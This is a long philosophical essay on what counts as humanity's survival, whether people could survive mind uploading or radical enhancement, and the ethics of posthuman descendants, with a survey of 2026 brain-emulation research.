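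Ord similarly writes that "it is not the human that is remarkable, but humanity", because cooperation in small bands let people form something larger than themselves. In *‘Humanity’*, an article on the meaning of the word, Finneron-Burns draws out the implication that humanity could remain the same thing even if every person in it were new. She compares it to a forest, where every tree eventually dies and the forest lasts only if new ones grow.

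The community answer cannot require people to know much about each other. For more than ten thousand years, the inhabitants of the Americas and those of Europe, Africa and most of Asia did not know that the others existed. If humanity required one community in which everybody knew of everybody else, humanity would not have existed until about five hundred years ago. A more plausible requirement is only that each group keep some connection with its own past.

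Communities can also take in members who are not kin. The machines in *AI successors* have a culture of their own. If that culture grew out of ours, and the machines thought of us as their predecessors and carried on our unfinished work, someone who identifies humanity with a community could say that humanity had survived. Ines and Tom would disagree.

### Finneron-Burns's four cases

Finneron-Burns reaches her own definition of humanity by testing simpler ones against cases. She begins with a dictionary definition, all living human beings taken together. On that definition, humanity goes extinct when the last *Homo sapiens* dies, as the dodo went extinct when the last dodo died.

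The case in *Last Man Standing* is meant to refute the idea that humanity survives as long as any humans are alive. A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children, but the population will never recover. Humanity has survived by the dictionary definition, and a total utilitarian, who adds up the happiness in the world, would prefer a few happy lives to none. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would ask what the point was.

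In *The Stupid Virus*, a virus spreads across the Earth and takes away people's ability to reason. Billions may live on, but without complex language, art or science. In another version, people come to depend so much on technology that they lose their intelligence, which is close to *Dependent humans*. The case challenges the idea that a large, healthy population of the species is enough for humanity to last. Finneron-Burns cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 described people for whom the sciences, the arts and moral progress matter much more than the sum of happiness. She argues that such people should not think the virus any better than extinction.

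In *Hell on Earth*, people can still think, but they all lead wretched lives, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. If humanity has not survived in this case either, then bodies and abilities together are not enough for survival, and the definition must include some degree of flourishing.

Unlike these cases, the last has no humans, only machines, either uploads or an AI that has become conscious. They reason, make discoveries, have emotions and live long lives without disease. If humanity is just a set of abilities and achievements, plus flourishing, it continues without us. Bostrom and Ord can accept that, since their definitions can include such beings. Finneron-Burns expects many people to object that they wanted *humans* to do the thinking and flourishing. She sympathises, but says they need to explain why human bodies matter. They could identify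 something valuable about the bodies themselves, or they could include bodies in the definition of humanity, though they would still have to justify doing so.

Her explanation draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. Which species writes the symphonies may not matter from the cosmic point of view, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. She concludes that humanity is "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", and that it has ended in all four cases.

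The cases are more convincing than the inference from them to the definition. Each of the first three supports the claim that an outcome would be about as bad as extinction, but it doesn't follow that the outcome *is* extinction. A couple whose marriage is so miserable that divorce would be no worse are still married. Finneron-Burns acknowledges that flourishing might be part of what humanity is or only what makes humanity worth having, and that it is unclear which Frick believes. She includes flourishing in the definition because the result reflects what many people value. That is a good reason to protect flourishing, but a weaker one for saying that humanity has ended wherever flourishing stops.

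Frick's generations are also a problem for her definition. They have human bodies and reason, each could develop a culture, and they might flourish in their way, so on a plain reading humanity has not ended. She could reply that "culture" means something people inherit, and that flourishing includes ties to past and future people. That reply would fit her view, since she lists social relationships and connections under flourishing, but she doesn't apply the finished definition to this case.

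### Why bodies?

Sauchelli finds the body condition unpersuasive. People may feel kinship with other humans, but that feeling is not by itself a good reason to choose one policy over another. We would need a strong reason to think that the kinship *should* matter to us.

Finneron-Burns could reply that not every attachment needs this sort of backing, since parents favour their own children without first looking for an independent argument. She could also say that a definition can record what people care about without proving them right to care. But she goes beyond recording it when she concludes that work on existential risk ought to concentrate on preserving human beings. A recommendation about everyone's future needs more support than a parent's preference does.

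Mogensen gives a better reply, though he is not responding to Sauchelli. He argues that what we should mean by "human" depends on why we care about human survival. Some people think that we should conserve valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with something as good. He says it is natural for them to define humanity by mental and physical similarity to people now alive. A body condition makes sense on that view and rests on a general principle about valuing things instead of on a feeling, but anyone who rejects the principle still has to answer Sauchelli's question.

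Kinship also doesn't closely track who has a human body. If your mother became an upload and could still talk to you about your childhood, you might well feel closer to her than to a stranger with a human body. It is also unclear what Finneron-Burns should say about *Edited descendants*. She uses "humans" for members of *Homo sapiens*, which suggests that humanity has ended in that case, at least by the interbreeding concept. Yet in a footnote about our evolving into another species of *Homo*, she presumes that most researchers would see nothing particularly bad in it, and takes this as a sign that people don't want to preserve the species itself. She could resolve the tension by letting "human bodies" include the bodies of our biological descendants, but she would then have to say how different those bodies may become.

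### Wretched periods and people without reason

Finneron-Burns doesn't discuss whether humanity, if it requires flourishing, stopped existing during the worst parts of its history, but her *Hell on Earth* case suggests that it didn't. In that case every life is wretched, and as far as anyone knows that has never happened. Even during the Black Death, some people somewhere were living tolerably well.

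This reply saves the historical record but has an odd implication. If a world dictatorship made everyone miserable for forty years and then collapsed, her definition would imply that humanity went extinct and came back, even though people were being born and raising children the whole time. She could avoid this by requiring only the *capacity* to flourish. But the victims of the dictatorship have that capacity, since they flourish once it falls, so a *Hell on Earth* of this kind would no longer count as the end of humanity. Her best option is probably to say that humanity ends only when flourishing has gone for good, which fits the ordinary idea that extinction is permanent. This still implies that humanity is already over under a dictatorship that will never fall, though the people living under it might think that they are what is left of humanity.

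The requirement of reason raises a different worry, because newborn babies cannot reason, and neither can some people with severe brain damage or advanced dementia. A definition that excluded them from humanity would be wrong and dangerous. Finneron-Burns provides most of a good reply when she says that humanity is separate from the individuals who make it up. Reason, culture and flourishing can then be conditions on humanity as a whole rather than on each member, just as a country can have a literature although some of its citizens cannot read. She doesn't say what makes an individual a member, but she could say that having a human body is enough.

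That still leaves the victims of *The Stupid Virus*, where humanity as a whole has lost its reason, not just some of its members. Saying that humanity has ended there doesn't imply that we could treat the survivors however we liked, unless a being has to belong to humanity to matter. Sauchelli holds that at least some animals deserve moral recognition without being part of humanity. Hull similarly questioned why we must all be essentially the same to have rights.

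## Could individual people survive becoming posthuman?

Humanity normally outlives everyone alive at a given time, but someone with the chance to become posthuman will probably have a more selfish question, which is whether she will still exist afterwards. This is easy to answer for some kinds of posthuman, such as a woman who stays vigorous for three hundred years, because she keeps the same living body and her mind continues from one day to the next. Uploading is much harder because it leaves the body behind, and whether that matters depends on what a person is.

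### Animals or minds

Animalism is the view that each of us is a living human organism. When you look in a mirror you see an animal, and animalists think that the animal is you. You were once an embryo, and you will last until the organism dies. (In one variant you go on existing as a corpse, which makes survival easier but no more attractive.)

On the psychological view, each of us is a mind, and a mind lasts as long as its mental life continues in the right way. According to Sauchelli, supporters of this view disagree about which mental states count (memories, character, plans, consciousness), how much must carry over from one day to the next, and whether these states must stay in the same brain.

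The two views give different answers in some medical cases. If machines keep a body alive after it has permanently lost all memory and experience, the animal survives without the mind. Or suppose surgeons could move your brain into another body. Many people feel that you would wake up in the new body, but this is hard to reconcile with the view that you are an animal, because the animal would be left on the operating table.

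Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17% a biological one. Another 12% thought that personal identity was a further fact beyond psychological or biological continuity.

### Three ways into a computer

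Chalmers describes three ways to upload a mind. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach themselves to the brain's neurons one at a time. Each device learns how its neuron behaves and then takes its place. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, slice it, record the neurons and connections in every layer, and load the result into a computer. Nondestructive uploading would record all this from outside and leave the brain unharmed, but nobody has a scanner that can do it.

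It is hard to see how anyone could survive as an upload that has no experiences. Chalmers argues that an upload would have experiences if the person's neurons were gradually replaced by devices that copied their behaviour perfectly. If consciousness disappeared during this process, it would either vanish all at once when a single neuron was replaced, or fade while the patient carried on talking normally and insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness would remain. People who think that only living tissue can be conscious will accept one of these alternatives instead, and for them the question of surviving as an upload doesn't arise. The rest of the debate about survival assumes that uploads can be conscious.

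For an animalist, destructive uploading is death, because slicing up the brain to scan it kills the animal. Nondestructive uploading leaves you as you were and creates somebody else. Gradual uploading is less clear. An artificial neuron needn't kill an animal any more than a pacemaker does, and if the heart and lungs keep working to the end, an animalist could say that you are still there with an artificial brain. But you could not leave your body, so even if a distant computer did your thinking by radio link, you would die when your body died.

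On the psychological view, you would normally survive gradual uploading, and most of the view's supporters would probably say the same of destructive uploading. The survey included a question about a teletransporter that destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate out of new matter, but none about uploads. Among philosophers who favoured the psychological view, 67% called teletransportation survival and 22% called it death. Among those who favoured the biological view, 12% called it survival and 70% called it death.

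### When the original is still there

Nondestructive uploading poses a problem for the psychological view. Chalmers imagines that a harmless scan of someone called Dave leaves two conscious beings: BioDave, with the old body, and DigiDave, in the computer. Both remember Dave's childhood and have his character. If continuing Dave's mental life is enough to be Dave, then both are Dave, which makes BioDave and DigiDave the same person. But BioDave could be eating lunch while DigiDave, unaware of it, is reading a book.

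When the scan leaves Dave's brain intact, the obvious answer is that only BioDave is Dave, and most of us would let him keep the house and the friends. DigiDave gets his mind from Dave's brain in the same way whether or not the scan destroys it. If he isn't Dave when the brain survives, it is hard to see why destroying the brain would make him Dave, so destructive uploading looks like death.

We could say instead that a person survives only if exactly one later being continues his mental life. Dave then survives destructive uploading, but the harmless scan kills him, because two later beings continue his mental life and he can't be both. Eric Olson points out in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* that this view has a strange consequence. For all he knows, Martians are copying his brain now, in which case he has just ceased to exist mid-sentence and a new person with his memories is finishing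 it.

A third possibility is that Dave is whichever later being is most closely related to him. That would be BioDave if he exists and DigiDave otherwise. Many people want these answers, but this view makes DigiDave's identity depend on whether somebody destroyed a brain in another room.

Derek Parfit responded to this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by questioning whether identity is what we should care about. In one of his cases, surgeons put the two halves of a person's brain into two different bodies, and both halves work. Neither of the resulting people can be identical to the original, for the same reason that BioDave and DigiDave can't both be Dave. Yet it would be odd to grieve, since the original person's mental life continues in both of them, as it does in ordinary survival. Parfit thought this continuing mental life, which he called relation R, is what matters, and that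 it usually accompanies identity but can occur without it.

Parfit wrote about brain halves and teletransporters, and Chalmers extends the idea to uploads. Dave would stand in relation R (psychological continuity and connectedness) to both BioDave, the biological original, and DigiDave, the upload, and he could look forward to both lives. This removes the contradiction of Dave being identical to two different people. But if both have what matters, it is no longer obvious why BioDave alone should keep Dave's house.

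### Can you send a person by telegraph?

Olson calls the assumption that a person could literally move from a human body to a computer the "central dogma of transhumanism". He grants, for the sake of argument, that a computer could support a conscious person, but he denies that this person could be you.

In one of his examples, two philosophical societies have a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death. The British society wants a replica to answer its questions about his work, to spare the real man the interrogation. The Austrian society wants the real man, to attract foreign visitors. Both load the same scan into the same kind of computer. An original is surely different from a copy, but if uploading moves people, neither society can do anything differently to make sure it gets the one it wants.

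Olson thinks this puzzle and the one about the two Daves reflect a deeper problem, which is that we are made of matter, and a material thing can't survive losing all its matter at once. It can replace its matter bit by bit, as our bodies do through eating and breathing. But nobody can send a dog by telegraph, because only information arrives and the dog stays where it was. Olson thinks the same is true of us, whether we are whole animals or just brains.

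Transhumanists sometimes reply that we are not made of matter at all. The inventor Ray Kurzweil suggests that a person is a pattern, like the one water makes as it rushes past rocks. If so, a person could be in two computers at once, just as *Moby-Dick* is in many printed books, and copying would no longer be a problem. Olson answers that patterns can't think, because they can't change. When we rearrange a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs stop forming one pattern and start forming another, but neither pattern changes. People do change, so a person can be at most an instance of a pattern, as a stone is too.

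Kurzweil might say that he meant a process, since processes do change and some of them move, as a wave crosses a lake without taking the water with it. But a wave can also divide, and we would then have to ask which half was the original, which is the same difficulty we had with the two Daves.

Olson thinks the best defence of the claim that Dave could get into the computer treats a person as spread out in time and made of stages, as a road is made of stretches. On this view, an object made up of Dave's stages before the scan and the computer's stages after it does get into the computer. But by the same reasoning, there is also an object made up of my stages until midnight and yours from then on. If I were going to be shot at dawn, it would be no comfort that this object would live. So the stages have to be connected in a way that gives me a selfish reason to care about the later ones.

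To test whether uploading provides such a connection, Olson imagines that kidnappers scan him harmlessly and create a computer person with his mind. They will torture one of the two, and they let him choose which. If uploading preserved what matters, he should be indifferent. But he would much prefer that they torture the computer person, and he suspects others would too.

This argument is aimed at Parfit as much as at the transhumanists. Parfit assumed that what matters between two people can't depend on whether some third person exists. If he was right, and if DigiDave doesn't have what matters while BioDave is alive, he wouldn't have it after a destructive scan either.

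A follower of Parfit can reverse this reasoning, starting from the conviction that destructive uploading preserves what matters and concluding that Olson's choice is a prejudice in favour of his own body. The kidnapping case can't settle the disagreement, because each side can explain the reaction away or insist on it. Olson says he is not very confident about it. *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022), his later chapter, again separates whether uploading could be just as good for us from whether it moves us into a computer. He seems surer that it doesn't move us, and his argument for that doesn't rely on the kidnapping case.

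### One per cent a month

Chalmers takes the case against destructive uploading seriously but offers a counterargument. Suppose that doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After one month he is surely still Dave. If he remains the same person from each month to the next, he is still Dave after 100 months, when his brain is wholly artificial. Anyone who denies this has to say in which month Dave died or, if the doctors replace one neuron at a time, which neuron's replacement killed him.

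The argument has the form of the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing a single grain never seems to stop it being a heap. A critic could therefore say that Dave survives a little less each month. Chalmers replies that our brains replace their matter over the years anyway, and few people think this is slowly killing them. He adds that Dave, unlike a heap, is conscious. If Dave stays awake throughout, a single stream of consciousness runs from beginning to end, which Chalmers considers an extremely strong reason to say that he is still there.

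But it doesn't seem to matter that the process takes 100 months. If Dave survives the slow version, he should survive one that takes hours, minutes or seconds, and it is hard to see why he would die if everything happened at once. This argument for surviving destructive uploading contradicts the argument from the two Daves, and Chalmers accepts that they can't both be sound. He leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is survival, and would take it if the alternative were an increasingly slow biological existence.

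One way to defend his preference is to argue that the intermediate stages matter to survival. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* bases the case for the gradual method on immanent causation, the way a thing brings about its own continued existence. Presumably the idea is that a half-replaced brain still keeps itself going, whereas after a scan an outside machine does everything. Wiley and Koene (2015) reject the preference in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider also think that both methods raise the same issues, but conclude that we should be pessimistic about both.

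Schneider's warning also applies to people who never leave their bodies. An enhancement is supposed to benefit the person who pays for it, but if it changes her so much that she no longer exists, it has replaced her with someone cleverer. A series of brain implants could do this, just as an upload could.

Chalmers thinks a person could survive a complete overhaul of her mind if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each step. Whether that answers Schneider depends on what continuity requires. If continuity between each step and the next is enough, the person survives. If she must also keep a fair share of her present memories and concerns, she will not survive enough of these changes, though by that standard an ordinary woman of ninety may not be the person she was at four. Animalists, who hold that a person is a human animal, have less reason to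 worry, because someone whose character has been rebuilt is still the same animal.

### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody can take up Chalmers's offer yet. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches what a brain does, from an emulation, which matches it by reproducing the brain's internal causes. A language model trained on your diary would be a simulation. If you asked it about a childhood holiday you never wrote about, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would remember the holiday or know that it didn't.

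The table gives the position in late 2026. The totals for the zebrafish and human brains are standard estimates.

| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | The whole nervous system, several times over | Crawling and simple responses to the senses |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in the female brain | The whole brain of a female; the brain and nerve cord of a male | Parts of feeding and grooming |
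| Zebrafish larva | Roughly 100,000 | Scans of the whole brain, with checking unfinished in 2025 | Some control of eye position, and turning to follow a moving scene |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | Roughly 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Nobody's brain; only tests of whether computers can handle the scale |

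The newest of these maps is the male fly's, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented in September 2026 as the largest brain map to date. It contains about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost more than eight trillion dollars.

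A map of the wiring is still a long way from a working brain. The best-known fly model, built by a Berkeley group in 2024, takes its connections, and the number of contacts in each, from the map. Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule of adding up incoming signals, firing at a threshold and resetting. When the researchers switch on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spreads to a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube, as it would in a real fly. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, reports that experiments on living flies confirmed some of the model's predictions but not others.

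The map doesn't record how strong each connection is, how it changes with learning, or how the chemicals that alter a brain's general state affect it. On the psychological view these are serious omissions, since neuroscientists generally think memories depend on the strength of connections. Zanichelli and colleagues found no model of any animal that did well on all their measures.

The simulated fly that Eon Systems announced in March 2026 has these gaps and some of its own. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), only a few neurons connect the brain model to the body. Some steer, one sets the walking speed and one extends the feeding tube. A separate model supplies the vision, and the company says that part is unfinished. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported at the time that Eon had not released its link between brain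 and body, and that it planned to emulate a mouse within two years. After the male fly's map came out, programmers posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could trace did not run the whole way from sensing to movement.

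A San Francisco start-up, Exin, has built a "digital twin" of a living mouse without copying its brain. IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* reports that an AI system showed the mouse pictures and played it sounds for three nights, predicted its reactions, and corrected its model of the mouse when the predictions were wrong. The work covers one animal and has not been peer reviewed. Even if it succeeds, the twin will be a simulation, because it copies only the mouse's responses.

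None of this tests whether a person would survive uploading. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* separates the question of whether artificial parts could function as a nervous system from whether the result would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Brain emulation research is relevant to the first question. Even a perfect emulation of Dave wouldn't settle whether it was the same person, because animalists and supporters of the psychological view would both expect it to have his memories and answer to his name.

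### When would an AI be one of us?

Theories of what a person is also affect which futures we should call disasters. Researchers usually talk about existential risks to *us*, and Sauchelli argues that we can't know what those are until we know what we are. If we are minds held together by memory, for instance, an event that wiped everyone's memory would threaten our existence, even if it left our bodies healthy.

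Sauchelli's property H, which covers *Homo sapiens* and properly related organisms, suits researchers who want our evolved descendants to count as us. But many transhumanists, presumably including Bostrom, believe that they could survive as uploads, which lack H. If everyone uploaded successfully, a definition of extinction based on H would count us as extinct, even though nobody had died according to the transhumanists' theory. Sauchelli concludes that transhumanists must give up either that belief or the definition.

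Some supporters of the psychological view could keep a version of H. If minds like ours can exist only in living nervous systems, a definition that requires a living nervous system will pick out the right beings. Animalists could instead widen their view to say that each of us is an organism of *Homo sapiens* or a properly related species. Sauchelli wonders whether such an open-ended either/or could be anybody's nature.

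Sauchelli also raises a hard case for the wider animalism. He imagines the environment deteriorating so badly that people replace everything except the upper parts of their brains with machinery, perhaps planning to return to flesh later. Too little of each organism remains to count as the same organism, so this animalist has to say that we have died out. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree. If they do, he thinks they should adopt a psychological view and stop describing AI as a threat to us *as* members of *Homo sapiens*.

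On either form of animalism, a non-biological AI can never be one of us. If we are minds, and consciousness needs living tissue, only an AI with the right tissue could be one of us. But if the right organisation is enough for a mind, a conscious AI with lasting memories and plans might count as one of us, and we might not be extinct even if only such AIs remained. That outcome could still be a catastrophe, depending on how everyone else had died. Sauchelli doubts that today's AI systems qualify, because he is not convinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness.

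A future being could be one of us, in this sense, without being any person alive now. An AI built from scratch might have the right kind of mind, but no living person would have become it. Sauchelli treats "us" as the sum of you, me and everybody else. But everyone in that sum will presumably be dead in 150 years, and that wouldn't count as extinction if they had living descendants. We can use a theory of what we are to identify which future beings are of our kind, but whether anybody alive now will be among them is a separate question.

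### People without a species

A species can therefore survive even though each of its members dies, as ours has for thousands of generations. In *Uploads* the reverse might happen. *Homo sapiens* is gone, but on the psychological view everyone who was alive on the day of the move may have survived it. That would be a terminal extinction in which nobody died. Humanity would also be over on Finneron-Burns's definition, which requires human bodies.

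If animalism is true, everyone dies in *Uploads* and is replaced by new people who wrongly believe that they used to be us. Parfit could answer that being replaced like this is about as good as surviving. If animalism is true and Parfit is wrong, *Uploads* would be the largest loss of life in history, even if the billions of replacements were happy.

The case doesn't specify which procedure people used, which would matter to Chalmers. He would be fairly comfortable if everyone's neurons had been replaced one by one, and much less comfortable if everyone had undergone a destructive scan. He also predicts that once people have friends and relatives who have been uploaded and behave just as they always did, the belief that uploading kills will come to seem faintly ridiculous. He is probably right about that, but the uploads would behave the same way even if the original people had died, so the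 change of opinion would not be evidence that they had survived.

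## How much enhancement would make people no longer human?

A woman who stays vigorous for three hundred years is posthuman by Bostrom's definition, but under that definition she can also still be human, and hardly any theory of the person implies that she has died. People who fear enhancement usually want to know when someone has lost something, which the definition doesn't address because it is about gaining something extraordinary.

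### A 170th birthday

Bostrom asks readers to imagine becoming posthuman in stages. At first your bad knee stops hurting, you remember names, and you can follow a long argument to its end. Instead of watching four hours of television a day, you play the saxophone in a jazz band and work on a novel. Plenty of people already live like this. Much later, you celebrate your 170th birthday. You have invented new art forms, and you talk with your friends in a language descended from English about thoughts and feelings that no unenhanced human could have.

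Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that gaining such a life could be very good for most people now alive. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched, just as some human ones are. He also thinks his view is a modest extension of what people already value, because they fit air bags to their cars and demand higher pay for dangerous work. In a survey he cites, only 27% of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up smoking and alcohol. He suspects that people give low figures at first because they imagine being ill during the extra years.

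That evidence supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. People can want better health and memory than they have now and still want to stop somewhere, just as most people would like a bigger house but few would like one with four thousand rooms.

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) answers the fear that posthumans would be degraded. "Dignity" can mean a moral status that entitles its holder to basic respect, or a kind of excellence that some people have more of than others. Bostrom argues that a posthuman could have both. We might look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, since we read, drive cars and live about three times as long as people did in the Pleistocene, yet we haven't lost our moral status. Bostrom also points out that most of the characters in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which critics of enhancement often cite, have stunted minds, which makes them closer to the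 people in *Dependent humans* than to anyone with a posthuman capacity.

### Agar's limit

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which he defines in *Humanity's End* (2010) as raising important abilities far beyond what is currently possible for humans. This is close to Bostrom's definition of a posthuman. Agar fears that radical enhancement would cut us off from the experiences that give our lives meaning. Rueda reports that Agar thinks members of one species can rightly value experiences that have no value for members of another.

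Someone who trains all winter might finish her first marathon in four and a half hours. If a drug made her as fast as the best runners alive, the marathon would still be a challenge. But if she could run it in ten minutes without getting out of breath, finishing would mean nothing to her, and she would have little to talk about with her old training partners.

Bostrom's own story contains a loss of this kind. Early in the process, you stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with your old friends, and you find new friends who discuss things that now seem more significant. He lists this among the improvements, though your old friends might disagree. Elsewhere in the essay, he considers commitments to particular people and projects, and attachment to a way of life, as reasons to doubt that becoming posthuman would be good for us.

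The best reply to Agar uses his own principle that the value of an experience depends on the species of whoever has it. If that is true, posthumans who never cared about our marathons lose nothing by not caring about them, just as we don't feel deprived of picking lice off each other's backs. So the principle gives a living person a reason not to transform herself, but a much weaker reason against having transformed descendants, who would have attachments of their own. They might also have harder contests. In Bostrom's story, the 170-year-old plays a game that demands everything her body and mind can do, so she still knows what it is to struggle.

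Agar could answer that since we are the ones deciding, we may use our own values, as grandparents may hope that their grandchildren will love the family farm. That hope is reasonable, but it doesn't show that descendants who don't share our values would live worse lives. Agar's argument is most convincing about people who are alive together and change at different speeds, because they can lose their connection to each other.

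### Fifty generations

To use Agar's distinction, we would have to know where moderate enhancement ends, and a family could pass that point without noticing. Suppose we could measure whatever matters about being human, and each generation kept 98% of what it inherited. After fifty generations, or roughly 1,250 years, about 36% (0.98⁵⁰) would remain.

| Each generation keeps | Left after 10 | Left after 50 | Left after 100 |
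|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

Parents in this story see children who are only 2% different from themselves, which is easy to put down to youth, so nobody ever sees the full drop from 100% to 36%. *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post by Sam Altman, gives a small present-day example. Altman writes that he can still remember having an attention span, while his friends' young children "don't even know that's something they should miss".

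The calculation assumes that what matters comes in amounts, that no generation recovers what an earlier one lost, and that nothing new makes up for the losses. English shows why the last assumption matters. It has lost most of the grammar and much of the vocabulary of *Beowulf*, through changes so gradual that parents and children always understood each other. But it gained as much as it lost, so few people regard modern English as the remaining 36% of a language. Tom would say the same of *Edited descendants*, while Ines would say that some of what was lost was irreplaceable. The result also depends on the rate, since if each generation keeps 99.9%, hardly anything is lost after fifty generations. But even if everyone is right that each step did almost no harm, the total harm can still be large.

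This is a problem for Mogensen's suggestion that future beings might count as human if we could endorse the steps that led to them. Each generation might endorse its own small step even if the first generation would be appalled by the last.

Small changes could add up to a different sort of being even if no single generation marks the change. Suppose we say humanity ends when less than half of what matters is left, and each generation keeps 98% of what the previous one had. The thirty-fourth generation would have 50.3% and the thirty-fifth 49.3%, but it would be absurd to call the parents human and their children not. That doesn't show that the first generation and the five-hundredth are the same sort of being, just as day and night differ even though no particular minute separates them.

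Philosophers disagree about the borderline cases in the middle of such a series. Some believe there is a sharp boundary but nobody can find out where it is. Others think there is no correct answer about these cases, or that being human is a matter of degree. All of them can agree about the clear cases at either end, so a vague line can still separate things that really differ.

Vagueness does make a line hard to defend in politics, because whoever proposes it has to explain why one more step would do harm. Governments face the same difficulty with the voting age. Good judgment doesn't arrive on a person's eighteenth birthday, but a country needs a rule, and eighteen is more sensible than four or sixty. We can also measure the loss without first finding the line, since 64% of what mattered has gone by the fiftieth generation whether or not we still call the people human.

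### Factor X

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worries less about what enhanced people would enjoy than about equal rights. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that people who differ in looks, talent and background have equal rights because of something they all share, which he calls Factor X. It is the way reason, language, feeling and other human qualities combine into a whole, rather than any one of them alone. He fears that if technology changed that whole, we might lose the basis for treating each other as equals. Bostrom quotes his warning that denying that every member of the human race has a special dignity "leads us down a very perilous path".

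Bostrom replies that one group can gain respect without another losing it. Western societies once gave full moral status only to some men, and later extended it to men without property, women and non-white people without taking it away from anyone else. He sees no reason why they could not extend it to posthumans in the same way.

A harder question for Fukuyama is who has Factor X. If it consists of abilities, newborn babies lack some of them, while a posthuman who kept every human ability and added others would seem to qualify. If it consists of belonging to the human species, babies have it and posthumans of another species don't, but then Fukuyama needs to explain why species should matter so much. He could reply that enlarging one part can spoil the whole, as one very loud singer can ruin a choir. That is sometimes true, but it would count only against particular enhancements, and someone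 would have to work out which ones.

Bostrom's history doesn't settle the matter, because women were already men's equals when they won the vote, and the people who had excluded them were wrong about the facts. An enhanced majority might actually reason better than everyone else. We know much less about how societies would handle a real, large and inherited inequality in mental ability than about how they correct false beliefs that people are unequal.

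### Could anyone rank above a person?

In "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan discussed the worry that enhanced beings might have a higher moral status than ours. Most people think that we may kill mice to save a human but may not kill a human to save mice. If the difference is due to our greater mental powers, then a being whose powers exceeded ours by as much as ours exceed those of mice might have a higher status than ours and be entitled to sacrifice us.

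On the threshold view, this could not happen. A being has the full moral status of a person if it has some basic capacity, such as the ability to understand moral reasons and answer for what it does. Having more of that capacity does not raise its status, just as a perfect score on a driving test earns the same licence as a bare pass. Buchanan finds this view more plausible than one on which status keeps rising with capacity, and he doubts that anyone has explained what a status above personhood would be.

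A critic can object that the threshold view is suspiciously convenient, since it places the last threshold at a capacity we already have. If mice could do philosophy, they might place it at the ability to feel pain. A defender can reply that answering to reasons is special because any two beings who can do it can make demands on each other and justify themselves, even if one argues far better than the other. Our failure to imagine a further capacity is no evidence that one exists, though there may be one that we can't conceive of, as mice can't conceive of accountability. It would be reckless to give up human equality for that unknown.

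Buchanan also points out that equal status doesn't guarantee equal rights. We regard ten-year-olds as full members of the moral community, but we don't let them vote or sign contracts. In *Mixed world*, the majority might arrange work, law and government around abilities that the minority lack. The majority could then treat unenhanced adults much as we treat children, while sincerely insisting that everyone has equal status.

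In 2002 George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi argued that posthumans might enslave or kill ordinary humans, or that ordinary humans might attack them first. They wanted the law to treat human cloning and all inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity. Bostrom answers that the tallest 90% of people could already band together to kill the shortest 10%, but they don't, because laws and institutions hold societies together across many kinds of difference. He also expects a continuum of differently modified people rather than two separate groups. The height example is only partly reassuring, because tall people would gain nothing from such an alliance and short people are as useful to them as anyone else, while an enhanced majority might not need the minority for anything.

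### Rueda's duty to a better species

Whether enhancement would lead to a continuum or to a second species depends partly on biology. Rueda describes how gene editing could produce a second species. Tools such as CRISPR can delete or replace stretches of DNA and insert new genes, including genes from other animals. Changes to the germline, the cells that carry genes to the next generation, pass to a person's children and accumulate. In the very long run, these changes could prevent the descendants of edited people from reproducing with humans, which is Rueda's criterion for calling them posthuman.

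He then gives an argument that we ought to bring this about. It starts from the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents who are going to have a child should have the one with the best prospects of a good life. Rueda applies the principle to humanity, which mostly intends to keep having descendants. If the best possible descendants would be posthuman, humanity ought to produce posthumans. Under what he calls the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, we have a duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence that is "substantially more valuable than its predecessors".

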